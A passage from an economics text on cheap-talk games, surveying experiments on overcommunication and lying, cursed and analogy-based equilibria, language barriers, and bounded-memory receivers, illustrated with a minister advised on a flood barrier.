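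Subjects again overcommunicated. With a bias of 2, babbling is the only equilibrium, but the correlations between states, messages and actions were still around 0.3. With a bias of 1, the best equilibrium separates state 1 from the other four, so senders should behave alike in states 2 to 5. This predicted threshold was not visible. Senders' most common messages were one or two above the state, and receivers chose higher actions as the messages rose.

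Wang and colleagues classified 18 percent of senders as level 0, 25 percent as level 1 and 25 percent as level 2. Another 18 percent fitted the equilibrium prediction, and 14 percent made the best reply to actual play.

The screen showed a table of both players' payoffs for every state and action. Senders looked at the row for the true state about five times as long as at any other row. But the receiver doesn't know the state, so a sender who wants to predict the receiver's reaction has to consider the other rows too. Senders also looked at their own payoffs at least 40 percent longer than at the receiver's.

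Within the row for the true state, senders classified as level 1 looked mostly at the payoffs for the action matching that state and for their ideal action. Senders classified as level 2 also looked one step further along the row. Five of the six subjects at these two levels had eye movements that fitted the level inferred from their messages better than any other level, and the sixth was a near tie.

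The evidence for level 2 is stronger than the evidence for level 1, because senders might look at the same two places as a level-1 sender just to work out the bias. The screen did not show the bias, so they had to compare payoffs, and the quickest way was to compare the ones in those two places.

The device also measured senders' pupils, which widen with mental effort, stress or arousal. Just after a decision, they were about 2 percent larger for each step between the state and the message. This could reflect guilt or effort. Wang and colleagues favour effort, partly because the senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs were also more deceptive. Their messages differed from the state by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for the others. If concern for the receiver held back lies, these senders should have lied less.

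Senders' eye movements helped reveal the state. A statistical model based on the message and the rows where the sender had looked longest predicted the state wrongly at most 40 percent of the time. Receivers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time with a bias of 1 and 77.9 percent with a bias of 2, and would have earned 16 to 21 percent more by following the model. Senders who knew about the model could make it less accurate by looking at other rows.

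### Whether practice removes the excess

Cai and Wang found no decline in overcommunication over 31 rounds with a bias of 4, which suggests that it is not just a beginner's mistake. The correlation between state and action was 0.139 in the first five rounds and 0.133 in the last six, and receivers' earnings fell slightly. However, subjects saw only the results of their own rounds.

In 2001, Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle gave subjects more to learn from by having six senders and six receivers meet repeatedly over 60 rounds and showing them a summary of what other senders had done. Cai and Wang note that senders there learned to reveal less and receivers learned to be less gullible. But the excess communication did not always disappear. In one of the games that Blume, Lai and Lim describe, senders in the best state still always got their ideal action in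 the last five rounds, even though that action is not part of any equilibrium. Senders in the middle state had a reason to imitate them, but did so too rarely to destroy the receivers' trust.

Communication broke down over time in an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*. Two senders with secret biases advised one receiver about a number between −100 and 100. Both exaggerated from the start, and did so more in later rounds. Blume, Lai and Lim add that receivers did well by averaging the two messages, and that level-k reasoning predicted much more exaggeration than occurred.

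Overcommunication has also been found outside the United States and in a market setting. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found it among Taiwanese subjects who played the five-state game from the eye-tracking study. Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz had earlier studied a market in which only the seller knew an asset's quality. In theory, buyers should be so suspicious that no trade takes place, whatever the seller says. Blume, Lai and Lim report that talk increased trade in the experiment, mainly because buyers believed inflated claims and bid too much. Since any trade created value, the buyers' gullibility raised the combined gains of buyers and sellers.

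Language models also played the sender in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. Most of the models' messages were those of a level-1 sender, and the fitted receiver replied as a level-1 receiver does. Because that receiver would have cancelled any further exaggeration, the results don't show how many more steps of reasoning a model would take.

### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

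A subject who tells the truth may dislike lying, may care about the receiver's earnings, or may expect to be believed. Lafky and colleagues trace the first two explanations to work such as Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiments, which found that people lied less when the lie did more harm. Given the same choice between two divisions of money, people were also less willing to take the larger share if they had to lie to get it. The lying costs in the previous section's models represent this kind of reluctance.

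Lafky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these motives from limited reasoning. In its main game, the state is Blue or Green with equal probability, and the sender can say "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z, and the payoffs depend on the state and that choice.

| Receiver's choice | Payoffs if the state is Blue | Payoffs if the state is Green |
|---|---|---|
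| X | 80 for each player | 30 for the sender, 10 for the receiver |
| Y | 10 for each player | 10 for the sender, 80 for the receiver |
| Z | 50 for each player | 50 for each player |

If the receiver always learned the state, a sender in state Green would get 10, but could get 30 by making the receiver believe the state was Blue. In every equilibrium, therefore, the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z.

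A selfish sender who expects the receiver to believe every message says "Blue" in state Blue and gets 80. In state Green, this sender's best message is "Either", which brings 50. Both messages are true, so an observer who sees only the messages could mistake this sender for someone who hates lying. Matthias Sutter showed in 2009 that many senders in Gneezy's setting deceived by telling the truth, because they expected the receiver not to believe it.

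To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to know what the sender expects. Lafky and colleagues put two subjects with the same role in a team and had them exchange opinions on how to play, with incentives to take the exchange seriously. These opinions revealed what subjects believed about their opponents.

Two more features of the experiment tested the rival motives. Subjects did not know which rounds would count for their own pay, but they knew whether the current round counted for their opponent's. A sender who cared about the opponent should have been more honest in the rounds that counted for the opponent. Subjects also reported private information to the experimenter in a task with no other player. If a taste for honesty explained overcommunication, those who were honest in this task should also have been honest in the game.

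Neither prediction was well supported. Honesty in the solitary task was a poor predictor of honesty in the game, and behaviour did not depend on whether the round counted for the opponent. These results also held in a version of the experiment without teams. Few senders had the beliefs that equilibrium requires, and at most half of the receivers did. But the great majority of senders in the main game chose the best reply to their stated beliefs, and most of the truthful messages were also best replies. In a second game, senders announced their intended action instead of private information. Subjects did not overcommunicate in this game, although their beliefs about each other were just as varied.

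Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited reasoning is the main cause, but stated beliefs may be partly an excuse. A person who is uncomfortable with lying can easily persuade a teammate that the receiver will believe the truth. The payoffs also make honesty attractive to almost anyone in state Blue, so a dislike of lying can affect behavior less in the main game than in Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, where honesty lowered a sender's payoff by more than 20 points a round.

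The two explanations, limited reasoning and a preference for honesty, may also depend on each other. The levels of reasoning start from honest senders and trusting receivers, and level-1 players would have no reason to expect such people if they never met any. Cai and Wang wondered whether a social motive such as trust drove the two subjects who were consistently honest and credulous. Wood estimated both influences together, with a model in which subjects reason at different levels and some prefer to tell the truth. Blume, Lai and Lim report that both helped explain the data and that limited reasoning mattered more.

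## Receivers who misread what messages reveal

Level-k players are wrong about how the other player reasons. But a minister who knows exactly how the adviser chooses words can still infer less from them than Bayes' rule implies. Such a minister isn't credulous, because they give no weight to a message's literal meaning.

### A minister who stays too close to the prior

Before hearing anything, the minister expects a need of 50 million. Suppose that a message moves the minister only part of the way from there to the average need that the message really implies. If that average is m, the minister spends

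χ × ½ + (1 − χ) × m,

where χ (the Greek letter chi) is the weight left on the prior. A rational minister has a χ of 0, and one who ignores every message has a χ of 1. The adviser knows χ. The flood barrier calculations below are original illustrations, not results from published papers.

Take the uniform-quadratic case with two intervals and a threshold at t. The two messages imply average needs of t/2 and (1 + t)/2, so the midpoint between the minister's two budgets is χ/2 + (1 − χ)(1 + 2t)/4. An adviser at the threshold wants t + b, which must equal that midpoint. Solving for t gives

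t = ½ − 2b/(1 + χ).

The threshold is above zero only if b is below (1 + χ)/4. Communication is therefore possible only at biases below 25 million if the minister is rational, and below 37.5 million if χ is 0.5.

At a bias of 30 million, a rational minister can only ignore the adviser. If χ is 0.5, an equilibrium exists with a threshold at 10 million, and the minister spends 27.5 million after the low message and 52.5 million after the high one. At the threshold, the adviser wants 40 million, halfway between the two budgets. The minister's expected loss is about 0.0665, compared with 0.0833 under babbling. The average budget is still 50 million, so the adviser's loss is again the minister's loss plus b², and the adviser gains as much as the minister does.

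The table shows the equilibrium with one threshold for other values of χ, at the same bias.

| Weight on the prior (χ) | Threshold | Budgets | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 million | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 2 million | 13.3 and 50.8 million | 0.0787 |
| 0.5 | 10 million | 27.5 and 52.5 million | 0.0665 |
| 0.8 | 16.7 million | 41.7 and 51.7 million | 0.0708 |
| 1 | none | 50 million | 0.0833 |

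### Why the adviser exaggerates less

An adviser with a bias of 30 million who sees a need of zero won't admit it to a rational minister, who would then spend nothing. A minister with a χ of 0.5 would act only partly on the same report and spend 25 million. That is close to the 30 million the adviser wants, so the adviser can admit that the need is zero.

This works only because the adviser expects the mistake. After the low message, the average need is 5 million, but the minister spends 27.5 million. A minister who noticed this would spend 5 million, and the adviser would then stop sending the low message. A rational minister would like to promise to under-react, but cannot make the promise binding.

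Under-reaction doesn't always discourage lying. A minister who clings to the prior sets a lower budget after "high" and a higher one after "low". A minister with a mediocre private source also responds less to the adviser, but this lowers only the budget that follows a false "high", which makes lying more attractive.

With a small bias, under-reaction can remove the limit on the number of intervals. Suppose the bias is 5 million and χ is 0.2. If the minister learned that the need was exactly 25 million, they would spend 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30 million, which is the adviser's ideal. Below that need, the minister would spend more than the adviser wants, and above it less. Because the two agree at 25 million, thresholds can be very close together near that point, and an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals. With three intervals, the thresholds are 25 and 50 million and the budgets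 are 20, 40 and 70 million. The expected loss is 0.0158, almost the same as a rational minister's 0.0159. As the number of intervals grows, the loss falls towards 0.0121. In general, the limit on the number of intervals disappears when χ is more than twice the bias, measured as a fraction of the 100 million range.

But under-reacting too much hurts the minister. With a χ of 0.5, the minister would lose 0.0208 even if the adviser revealed every need exactly, because the minister would make too little use of the information. A minister facing an adviser with a small bias therefore gains from the error only if it is small.

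Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023) study this kind of receiver in *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*. They find that expected welfare exceeds the upper bound for a rational receiver. The example above fits this result, since with a bias of 30 million, no mediator can bring a rational minister's loss below 0.07, but the minister with a χ of 0.5 loses only 0.0665 without one. They explain that prior bias weakens the link between message and response without corrupting the message's content. A faulty channel also weakens that link, but it makes some of the messages that arrive false. They also show that when the prior bias is strong enough, direct talk is the best of all communication protocols, so a mediator would add nothing.

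### Cursed equilibrium

Economists had already described a similar error in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, each with its own estimate of the reserves, the most optimistic one tends to win and then regret it. Bidders who understood that a rival's low bid reflects a low estimate would bid more cautiously. Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed in *Cursed Equilibrium* that players correctly predict the distribution of others' actions but underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know.

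Applied to the minister, the definition has three parts. Let σ(m | t) be the probability that the adviser sends message m when the need is t, and let σ̄(m) be the average of this probability over all needs, using the prior. A minister who is cursed to degree χ acts as if the adviser sent m with probability

χσ̄(m) + (1 − χ)σ(m | t)

when the need is t. The minister then applies Bayes' rule to this mistaken strategy and chooses the best budget. In a χ-cursed equilibrium, every player makes the best reply to others in this sense.

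The adviser from the first section always says "sixty" when the need is 60 million and says it one time in three when the need is 30 million. The average probability of "sixty" is 2/3. A minister with a χ of 0.5 thinks the adviser says it with probability 5/6 at the higher need and 1/2 at the lower one. The minister therefore puts the probability of the higher need at 5/8 instead of the correct 3/4, and spends 48.75 million instead of 52.5 million.

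The figure of 5/8 is also halfway between the prior of 1/2 and the correct 3/4, because a cursed belief is always χ times the prior plus 1 − χ times the correct belief. With squared losses, the cursed minister therefore spends exactly what the minister in the worked example does, and the thresholds are the same. The adviser cannot make this error, because the minister has no private information to overlook.

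Prior-biased inference departs from Bayes' rule, so as a general habit it would also affect a minister who read the engineers' report directly. Cursedness is a mistake only about how other people's actions depend on their information, so a cursed minister would read the report correctly and misjudge only the adviser's account of it.

Theorists also disagree about whether cursed players hold the wrong belief. In Eyster and Rabin's definition, the minister believes that the adviser's words are partly independent of the need. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) instead treats cursedness as a pure error of inference, in which the minister correctly predicts what each adviser would say but neglects this when choosing a budget. It cites a 2025 experiment in which subjects bid against computer players that copied the subjects' own past bidding. The subjects presumably knew how they had bid, and the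 results counted against the view that cursed players hold the wrong belief.

The same work shows that a fully cursed equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a different game, in which each player's payoff depends only on that player's own information. The fully cursed minister judges each budget by its average payoff over all possible needs, and no message changes that average. The minister therefore spends 50 million every time, and the adviser gains nothing by lying.

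### When there is more than one stage

Eyster and Rabin's concept treats players as choosing complete plans at the start, so it doesn't describe how beliefs change during a conversation. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) adds a rule for this. At each stage, players compute the average strategy from their current beliefs, mix it with the true strategy using the same weight χ, and update by Bayes' rule. The new belief is therefore χ times the belief from the previous stage plus 1 − χ times the correct update of that belief. Players must also choose the best continuation at every point, given these beliefs.

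When the adviser sends only one message, the sequential concept agrees with the earlier one except after messages that the adviser never sends. After those messages, the earlier concept allows any belief, while the sequential one requires the minister to assign each need at least χ times its prior probability. This restriction can eliminate equilibria in costly signalling. It doesn't change the outcomes in cheap talk, because the minister can always interpret an unused message in the same way as one already in use.

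Cursed sequential equilibrium implies that repeating a message makes it more persuasive. *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) describes a broadcaster who earns money for every true announcement and so always reports honestly whether the state is good or bad. The two states are equally likely. A rational listener who hears "good" is certain at once. A listener with a χ of 0.6 is 70 percent sure after the first "good" and 82 percent sure after the second. If investing pays off only when the state is good with a probability of at least 75 percent, this listener will refuse after one announcement and agree after two, although the second adds no information.

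When messages aren't exaggerated, under-reacting to them only does harm. Fong and colleagues show this for a public good that two people can provide only by both contributing. The good is worth 1 to each, and each privately knows their own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. Without talk, neither contributes. If both can first announce whether they are willing, rational players say yes when their cost is below 1, and contribute if they both said yes. With a χ of 0.5, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.75, because each player still suspects after a "yes" that the other's cost may be too high, and puts the chance that the other will contribute at only 75 percent. As χ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and talk becomes useless. Under the original cursed equilibrium, the threshold stays at 1, because one player's cost doesn't directly affect the other's payoff.

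Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li proposed a different extension in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022). Their players draw correct conclusions from the actions they see, but fail to recognise how other players' unseen or future actions would depend on events. Fong and colleagues point out that in a signalling game this moves the error from the receiver to the sender, who partly believes the receiver will respond in the same way to every message.

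In cheap talk, that error doesn't change the thresholds unless it is complete. Suppose the adviser thinks there is some chance that the minister's budget won't depend on the message. The adviser's expected loss in that case is the same for every message, so the adviser still ranks the messages as a rational adviser would. Only an adviser who was sure that the message had no effect would be indifferent between them.

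### Whether people under-react

Two signalling games that Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt ran in the laboratory in 1993, and that Fong and colleagues re-examine, give some evidence that receivers are cursed. The sender had one of two equally likely types, and payoffs depended partly on the message itself. Standard theory predicts the same behaviour in both games, but in the later rounds senders of the first type chose one message 97 percent of the time in one game and never in the other. Brandts and Holt suggested that naive receivers thought both types equally likely whatever message they saw. Cursed sequential equilibrium with χ above 2/3 predicts this difference between the games. It also correctly predicts that senders of the second type behave alike in both games, but it predicts that they always send the same message, and about 45 percent sent the other one.

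The cheap-talk experiments are less favourable to cursedness. In Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, receivers who under-reacted to the message "9" should have chosen an action between 5, the prior mean, and 5.96, the average state when that message was sent. The average action was actually 6.61. Actions after "7" were also too high, which is consistent with under-reaction, but receivers who gave some weight to the literal number would have erred upwards after both messages. Credulity therefore explains these two errors better than cursedness does, though there may have been receivers of both kinds.

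### Ministers who sort needs into broad classes

A minister may draw an inference that is too coarse rather than too weak. Suppose the ministry's archive files past advice under two headings, one for barriers that needed less than 55 million and one for those that needed more. The minister knows how often advisers used each word under each heading, but not how their words varied with the amount needed within a heading.

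Jehiel and Koessler (2008) give the general definition in *Revisiting games of incomplete information with analogy-based expectations*. Players group the states into analogy classes and choose the best reply to the opponent's average strategy in each class. The minister draws the correct inference from a message about which class the need belongs to, but learns nothing about where it lies within that class. If there is only one class, the minister is fully cursed. *The partially cursed and the analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2009) shows that even partially cursed equilibria correspond to analogy-based ones.

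With a bias of 30 million and a boundary at 55 million, there is an equilibrium with a threshold at 10 million. The adviser says "low" only for needs below 10 million, which all fall under the lower heading. The minister treats every need under that heading as equally likely and spends 27.5 million. The adviser says "high" for needs from 10 to 100 million, and half of these fall under each heading. The minister spends the average of 27.5 and 77.5 million, which is 52.5 million. The threshold and budgets are the same as for the minister with a χ of 0.5, so the loss is again 0.0665. This illustrates Jehiel and Koessler's finding that a receiver's grouping may make it easier to transmit information in Crawford and Sobel's game.

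The adviser still divides the needs into intervals because of the adviser's preferences over a given set of budgets, but the number of classes now limits the number of intervals. Two intervals inside the same class would lead to the same budget, so they count as one. Only intervals that cross a boundary between classes can add further budgets. With two classes, at most three different budgets are possible, however small the bias.

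This result is vulnerable because it depends on where the boundary lies. If the archive's boundary were at 10 million instead of 55 million, babbling would be the only equilibrium at this bias. Jehiel (2026) acknowledges in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that nearly all applications treat the grouping as a given characteristic of the player, like preferences. A theorist who can choose the classes freely can therefore explain a wide range of behaviour. A later section uses the same idea to describe how people remember their own lies.

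### Words the adviser does not understand

In Hagenbach and Koessler's *Cheap talk with coarse understanding* (2020), the sender has the coarse expectations. Each sender privately knows which messages they understand. For the messages they don't understand, they know only the receiver's average response to all of them, not the response to each one.

Suppose an adviser with a bias of 30 million can report one of three codes from a technical manual, A, B or C, but understands only A. In one equilibrium, the adviser sends A for needs below 2 million, B for needs from 2 to 51 million, and C for larger needs. The minister understands all three codes and spends 1, 26.5 or 75.5 million in response. To the adviser, B and C are the same gamble, with even odds that the minister spends 26.5 or 75.5 million. At a need of 2 million, the adviser wants 32 million and finds this gamble about as bad as the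 1 million that A would bring. The minister's loss is 0.0196, less than a quarter of the loss from babbling.

At a need of 40 million, the adviser wants 70 million and would do much better with C than with B, but doesn't know that. The adviser can therefore report in intervals without being indifferent between the actual budgets at every threshold. The threshold at 51 million could be almost anywhere, since the adviser has no preference between B and C. For the same reason, only habit or the manual makes the adviser use the two codes informatively, and choosing between them at random would be just as sensible.

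Hagenbach and Koessler find that a sender's partial understanding of messages can help a moderately biased sender transmit information. It can also explain why a sender who wants the same thing in every state both informs the receiver and lies. For example, a sender who always wants the largest budget can't ask for it without knowing which message leads the receiver to grant it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Partial Language Competence*, receivers may also fail to understand some messages.

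### When a word may be missing

Andreas Blume and Oliver Board's *Language Barriers* (2013) also treats competence as private information, but its players are fully rational. They may be unable to use or tell apart some messages, and everyone correctly allows for this. The paper deals mainly with players who want the same thing, and finds that communication usually remains possible but can suffer badly, even when everyone knows that everyone's competence is adequate.

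Suppose advisers have no bias, but three in eight lack the word "high" and must always say "low". A minister who hears "low" can't tell whether the need is small or the adviser lacks the other word, and spends 40 million. On hearing "high", the minister spends 80 million. An adviser who knows both words then says "high" only for needs above 60 million, the midpoint of the two amounts, instead of above 50 million. That adviser still reports intervals, but the minister who hears "low" can't rule out any need. Blume and Board show that the best use of such a language mixes information about the state with information about the speaker's competence in this way.

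When interests conflict, the confusion can be useful. Board and Blume (2009), in the working-paper version of *Language Barriers*, show that an imperfectly shared language can substitute for a mediator. Suppose the bias is 30 million and 13.5 percent of advisers lack the word "high", so they always say "low". Fluent advisers say "low" for needs below 13.3 million and "high" otherwise. The minister spends 30 million after "low" and 56.7 million after "high". The best mediator described earlier used the same threshold and budgets, and recommended 30 million at random in 13.5 percent of the cases above the threshold. The minister's loss is therefore the same 0.07.

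## Receivers with few memory states

The minister in the last section drew the wrong conclusion from the adviser's message, but a minister may also draw the right conclusion and later forget it. Suppose the adviser reports in spring, and by the time the budget is set in autumn, the minister remembers only which of K labels they gave the advice. The minister knows about this limit and exactly which messages each label covers.

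### Labels for a single message

When the bias is 5 million, three labels are enough for the minister, because the adviser sends only three different messages even in the best equilibrium.

A minister with two labels has to put two of those messages under the same one. If the minister combines the middle and top messages, the remaining threshold rises from 13.3 to 40 million, as shown earlier, and the players reach the two-interval equilibrium. The minister then loses 0.0233 instead of 0.0159. Similarly, a minister with K labels can play the equilibrium with K intervals whenever K is below the maximum number of intervals.

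The table gives the minister's expected loss in the best equilibrium that the labels allow.

| Bias | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0833 | 0.0209 | 0.0095 | 0.0057 | 0.0033 |
| 5 million | 0.0833 | 0.0233 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |
| 10 million | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |

Having too few labels hurts the minister most when the players nearly agree, because the adviser can then convey more information. With a bias of 1 million, a minister with two labels loses about six times as much as one with seven.

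Forgetting can even help a minister whose office misfiles some messages at random. Suppose the bias is 30 million, so that ordinary talk conveys nothing, and the office files every "low" message correctly but puts a random 13.5 percent of the "high" messages under "low". If the minister sees only the label in autumn, this has the same effect as some advisers lacking the word "high", as in the last section. The adviser can again report whether the need is above 13.3 million, and the minister's loss falls to 0.07.

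The office must follow the filing rule even when the minister would prefer otherwise. A minister who filed the messages personally would, on hearing "high", expect a need of 56.7 million and always want the correct label. The adviser would foresee this and stop sending the low message. Whether forgetful receivers can commit to an updating rule matters even more when evidence arrives over time.

### Learning from a long run of evidence

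Suppose the minister now has to decide only whether to build the barrier, which is equally likely to be needed or not, and no adviser is involved. Engineers deliver one survey after another, and each survey independently gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. A minister with perfect memory would keep a tally and eventually become almost certain, but one with few memory states can't keep a tally of unlimited length.

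Suppose the minister has three memory states, "against", "undecided" and "for". The simplest rule moves the minister one step up after a survey result of "needed" and one step down after "not needed", and leaves them in place when there is no further step to take. If the barrier is needed, the minister's long-run time in the three states is in the ratio 9 to 21 to 49. A minister who tosses a coin when undecided is then right 75 percent of the time.

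The minister can do better by rarely leaving the two extreme states. Suppose a minister who is "for" or "against" moves to "undecided" after only one in a hundred contrary surveys. If the barrier is needed, the minister still divides time between "for" and "against" in the ratio 49 to 9, because getting from one to the other still requires acting on two contrary surveys. But the minister now spends hardly any time undecided, and is right 84.4 percent of the time. As the chance of leaving shrinks, this figure approaches 49/58, or 84.5 percent.

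If the chance of leaving is zero, the first survey permanently determines the minister's decision, which is right only 70 percent of the time. This example therefore has no best rule, though some rules come arbitrarily close to the limit.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the limit for any number of memory states and any prior. It depends on the likelihood ratio of each possible signal, meaning how many times more probable the signal is if the barrier is needed than if it is not. Let γ (gamma) be the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest. For these surveys the two ratios are 7/3 and 3/7, so γ is 49/9, or about 5.4. If the prior probabilities of the two states are π₀ and π₁, the lowest error rate that a minister with m memory states can approach is

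(2√(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹) − 1) / (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1),

provided that γᵐ⁻¹ is at least as large as the ratio of the more likely state's prior to the less likely one's. Otherwise the minister can do no better than follow the prior. With even priors and surveys of accuracy q, the chance of being right approaches qᵐ⁻¹/(qᵐ⁻¹ + (1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹). Each further memory state is worth one more survey in the tally.

### Why randomising saves memory

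A random rule can replace a counter. Suppose the minister has a gauge instead of surveys, and it sounds an alarm on 10 percent of days if the barrier is needed and on 0.1 percent of days if it is not. The minister has two memory states, "for" and "against". A minister who is "for" only on days with an alarm is right 55 percent of the time, averaged over the two cases, because the gauge is silent on most days even when the barrier is needed. A minister who stays "for" permanently after the first alarm ends up wrong whenever the barrier is not needed, because a false alarm eventually occurs.

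Now suppose the minister switches to "for" at every alarm and gives up that view after each silent day with a probability of about 1 in 95. The minister is then right 91 percent of the time. This random rule makes the minister wait about 95 silent days on average, without the roughly 95 memory states needed to count them.

Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that randomising can save an arbitrarily large amount of memory. For any number of memory states, there are problems in which every deterministic rule with that many states is hardly better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory is enough for a deterministic rule to beat the best randomised one, however large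 the memory already is. Randomising therefore helps a minister with three memory states much more than one with a million, who gains very little from it.

### Stubbornness as good use of memory

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied a decision maker who, before each new signal, has a small, fixed chance of having to decide. With three or more memory states, the best rule is to leave the two extreme states only rarely. The chance of leaving shrinks as the expected run of signals gets longer, but it never reaches zero. With five memory states and surveys that are right 70 percent of the time, this decision maker can be right almost 97 percent of the time after a long run of evidence. One who never left the extreme states would be right 84.5 percent of the time, as if they had only three memory states.

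Over a short period, the citizens' behaviour would look like prejudice. Suppose two citizens have four memory states each, numbered from most opposed to the barrier to most in favour. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both read the same three surveys, and the results are "not needed", "needed" and "needed", in that order. The first citizen drops to state 1 after the first survey and probably ignores the other two. The second drops to state 2, then climbs to 3 and then 4. Each is now more convinced of their original view. Wilson connects this with a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and moved further apart.

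Wilson's decision maker, who knows the best rule, never gains by departing from it once, whatever memory state they are in. Wilson's published article (2014) therefore describes the rule as an equilibrium of a game in which a new player acts in each memory state in each period. The rule that is best to plan is also best to follow here, but this depends on the problem having the same chance of ending in every period and on the decision maker having no opponent.

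### An adviser who is either honest or hostile

*Reputation and Bounded Memory* (Monte, 2006) added an opponent, using Sobel's 1985 model of credible advice. Each year the river is as likely to flood as not, and an adviser who knows whether it will flood gives the minister a forecast. The minister chooses a level of preparation between 0 and 1 and loses the squared distance from the right level, which is 1 if there is a flood and 0 if there isn't. At the end of the year everyone sees whether the river flooded, so the minister learns whether the adviser lied. The adviser is either honest and always tells the truth, or hostile and gains whatever the minister loses. The forecast is still cheap talk when the minister has to act on it, but because the minister can check it afterwards, a hostile adviser may want to build up trust before abusing it.

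The minister has n memory states. They remember everything that has happened during the current year, but carry only their memory state into the next. They know that they forget, and they choose each move to suit their beliefs at that moment. Because they won't remember departing from their usual rule, they take their own future behaviour as given. Monte compares this to a series of people who share the same interests, each of whom can leave the next only one of n notes.

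Monte shows that the updating rule must then be simple, at least when the relationship is likely to last a long time.

- After a lie, the minister moves to the lowest memory state and stays there for good, ignoring the adviser and choosing 1/2 every year.
- After a truthful report, the minister never moves down.
- The minister starts just above the lowest state.
- A minister who has more reason to trust the adviser after a truthful report never moves to a lower state than one who has less.

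With only two memory states, "trust" and "distrust", the minister starts in "trust" and moves permanently to "distrust" after the first lie. A hostile adviser lies in the first year because waiting wouldn't earn them any more trust. Yet the minister in "trust" believes every report almost completely. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be honest or hostile, and the relationship ends each year with a probability of 1 in 1,000. An honest adviser keeps the minister in "trust" for 1,000 years on average, and a hostile one for a single year. The minister can't tell which year it is, so while in "trust" they are 99.9 percent sure of being told the truth. The hostile adviser benefits because the minister can't remember whether they have had a chance to catch a lie.

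### Testing the adviser

With three memory states, the minister can regard the adviser as an enemy, a friend or still unclear. Monte works out the case where each year counts for 80 percent as much as the one before. If an honest and a hostile adviser are equally likely, the minister starts in "unclear" and expects a report to be true 73 percent of the time. After a truthful report, the minister moves to "friend" with 61 percent probability and otherwise stays in "unclear".

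The minister doesn't always move up after a truthful report, because every hostile adviser would then tell the truth at first, and the minister would learn nothing from a truthful report. Lying to a minister in "unclear" brings the hostile adviser 0.53 this year and a total of 1.00 in later years, when the minister disbelieves the adviser. If one truthful report always earned the minister's complete trust, telling the truth would bring only 0.08 this year but 1.60 afterwards, because the adviser could lie to a minister who no longer had any doubts. When the minister moves up only 61 percent of the time, truth and lies are worth the same to the hostile adviser, who sometimes lies at once.

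Random updating thus substitutes for counting truthful reports, as it does in learning without an opponent, and also tests the adviser by making a reputation slower to earn. The test is longer when the minister initially trusts the adviser less. The chance that the minister stays in "unclear" after a truthful report is 5 percent if the initial probability that the adviser is honest is 0.7, and 62 percent if it is 0.3. If that probability is above about 0.72, the minister always moves up after one truthful report.

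Monte also computed what a minister could achieve by committing to a rule in advance. With even odds that the adviser is honest, a committed minister does better by staying in "unclear" 43 percent of the time instead of 39 percent. Without commitment, the minister couldn't follow this rule, because after a truthful report they would always prefer to move up. In this case, commitment reduces the total loss only from 0.8181 to 0.8178.

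### An adviser who can stop the evidence but not invent it

Commitment matters far more in *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025), first circulated as *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality*. In the model, a fully rational adviser faces a minister with m memory states.

In the flood barrier example, the adviser knows whether the barrier is needed and wants it built either way. The minister wants to build it only if it is needed, and gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. In each period the adviser decides whether to commission another survey. Every result is public, and the adviser cannot forge or choose it. When the adviser stops, the minister decides based on their current memory state. The game also ends if the minister reaches a memory state that no survey can change. If it never ends, both get nothing. Neither player minds waiting.

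This differs from pure cheap talk because the surveys are real evidence. The minister can learn from them, and the adviser controls only when they stop. With unverifiable claims alone, an adviser who always wants the same decision can't inform the minister, except in special cases such as a minister who chooses at random.

Before the surveys begin, the minister announces a protocol. It sets the minister's starting memory state, the chance of moving from each memory state to each other one after each survey result, and the chance of building in each memory state if the adviser stops there. The adviser knows the protocol and always sees the minister's current memory state.

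### Why ordinary protocols can be manipulated

Suppose the minister has three memory states, "against", "undecided" and "for", and starts in "undecided". A "needed" survey result moves them one state toward "for", and a "not needed" result moves them one state toward "against". "For" is final, while in "against" the minister refuses to build but will still look at new surveys. The adviser can get the barrier built every time. If it isn't needed, the adviser keeps commissioning surveys until enough misleading ones come in a row. With surveys that are right 70 percent of the time, this takes about 11 surveys on average. The minister always builds, and so is right only half the time.

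The near-optimal rule for learning without an opponent fails in the same way. A minister who leaves the extreme states one time in a hundred would be right 84.4 percent of the time if the surveys continued whatever state the minister was in. But an adviser who controls the surveys stops them once the minister is in "for". If the minister is harder to persuade, the adviser just waits longer.

Liu and Miao note that even a somewhat impatient adviser can manipulate the rules in Wilson's model, because the minister still leaves the extreme states too often. Lowering the chance of building in "for" doesn't fix this, because the adviser, though worse off, still steers the minister into that state whether or not the barrier is needed. Whenever the minister can keep moving among a set of memory states indefinitely, the adviser can wait for the one the adviser likes best.

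### Two memory states that end the conversation

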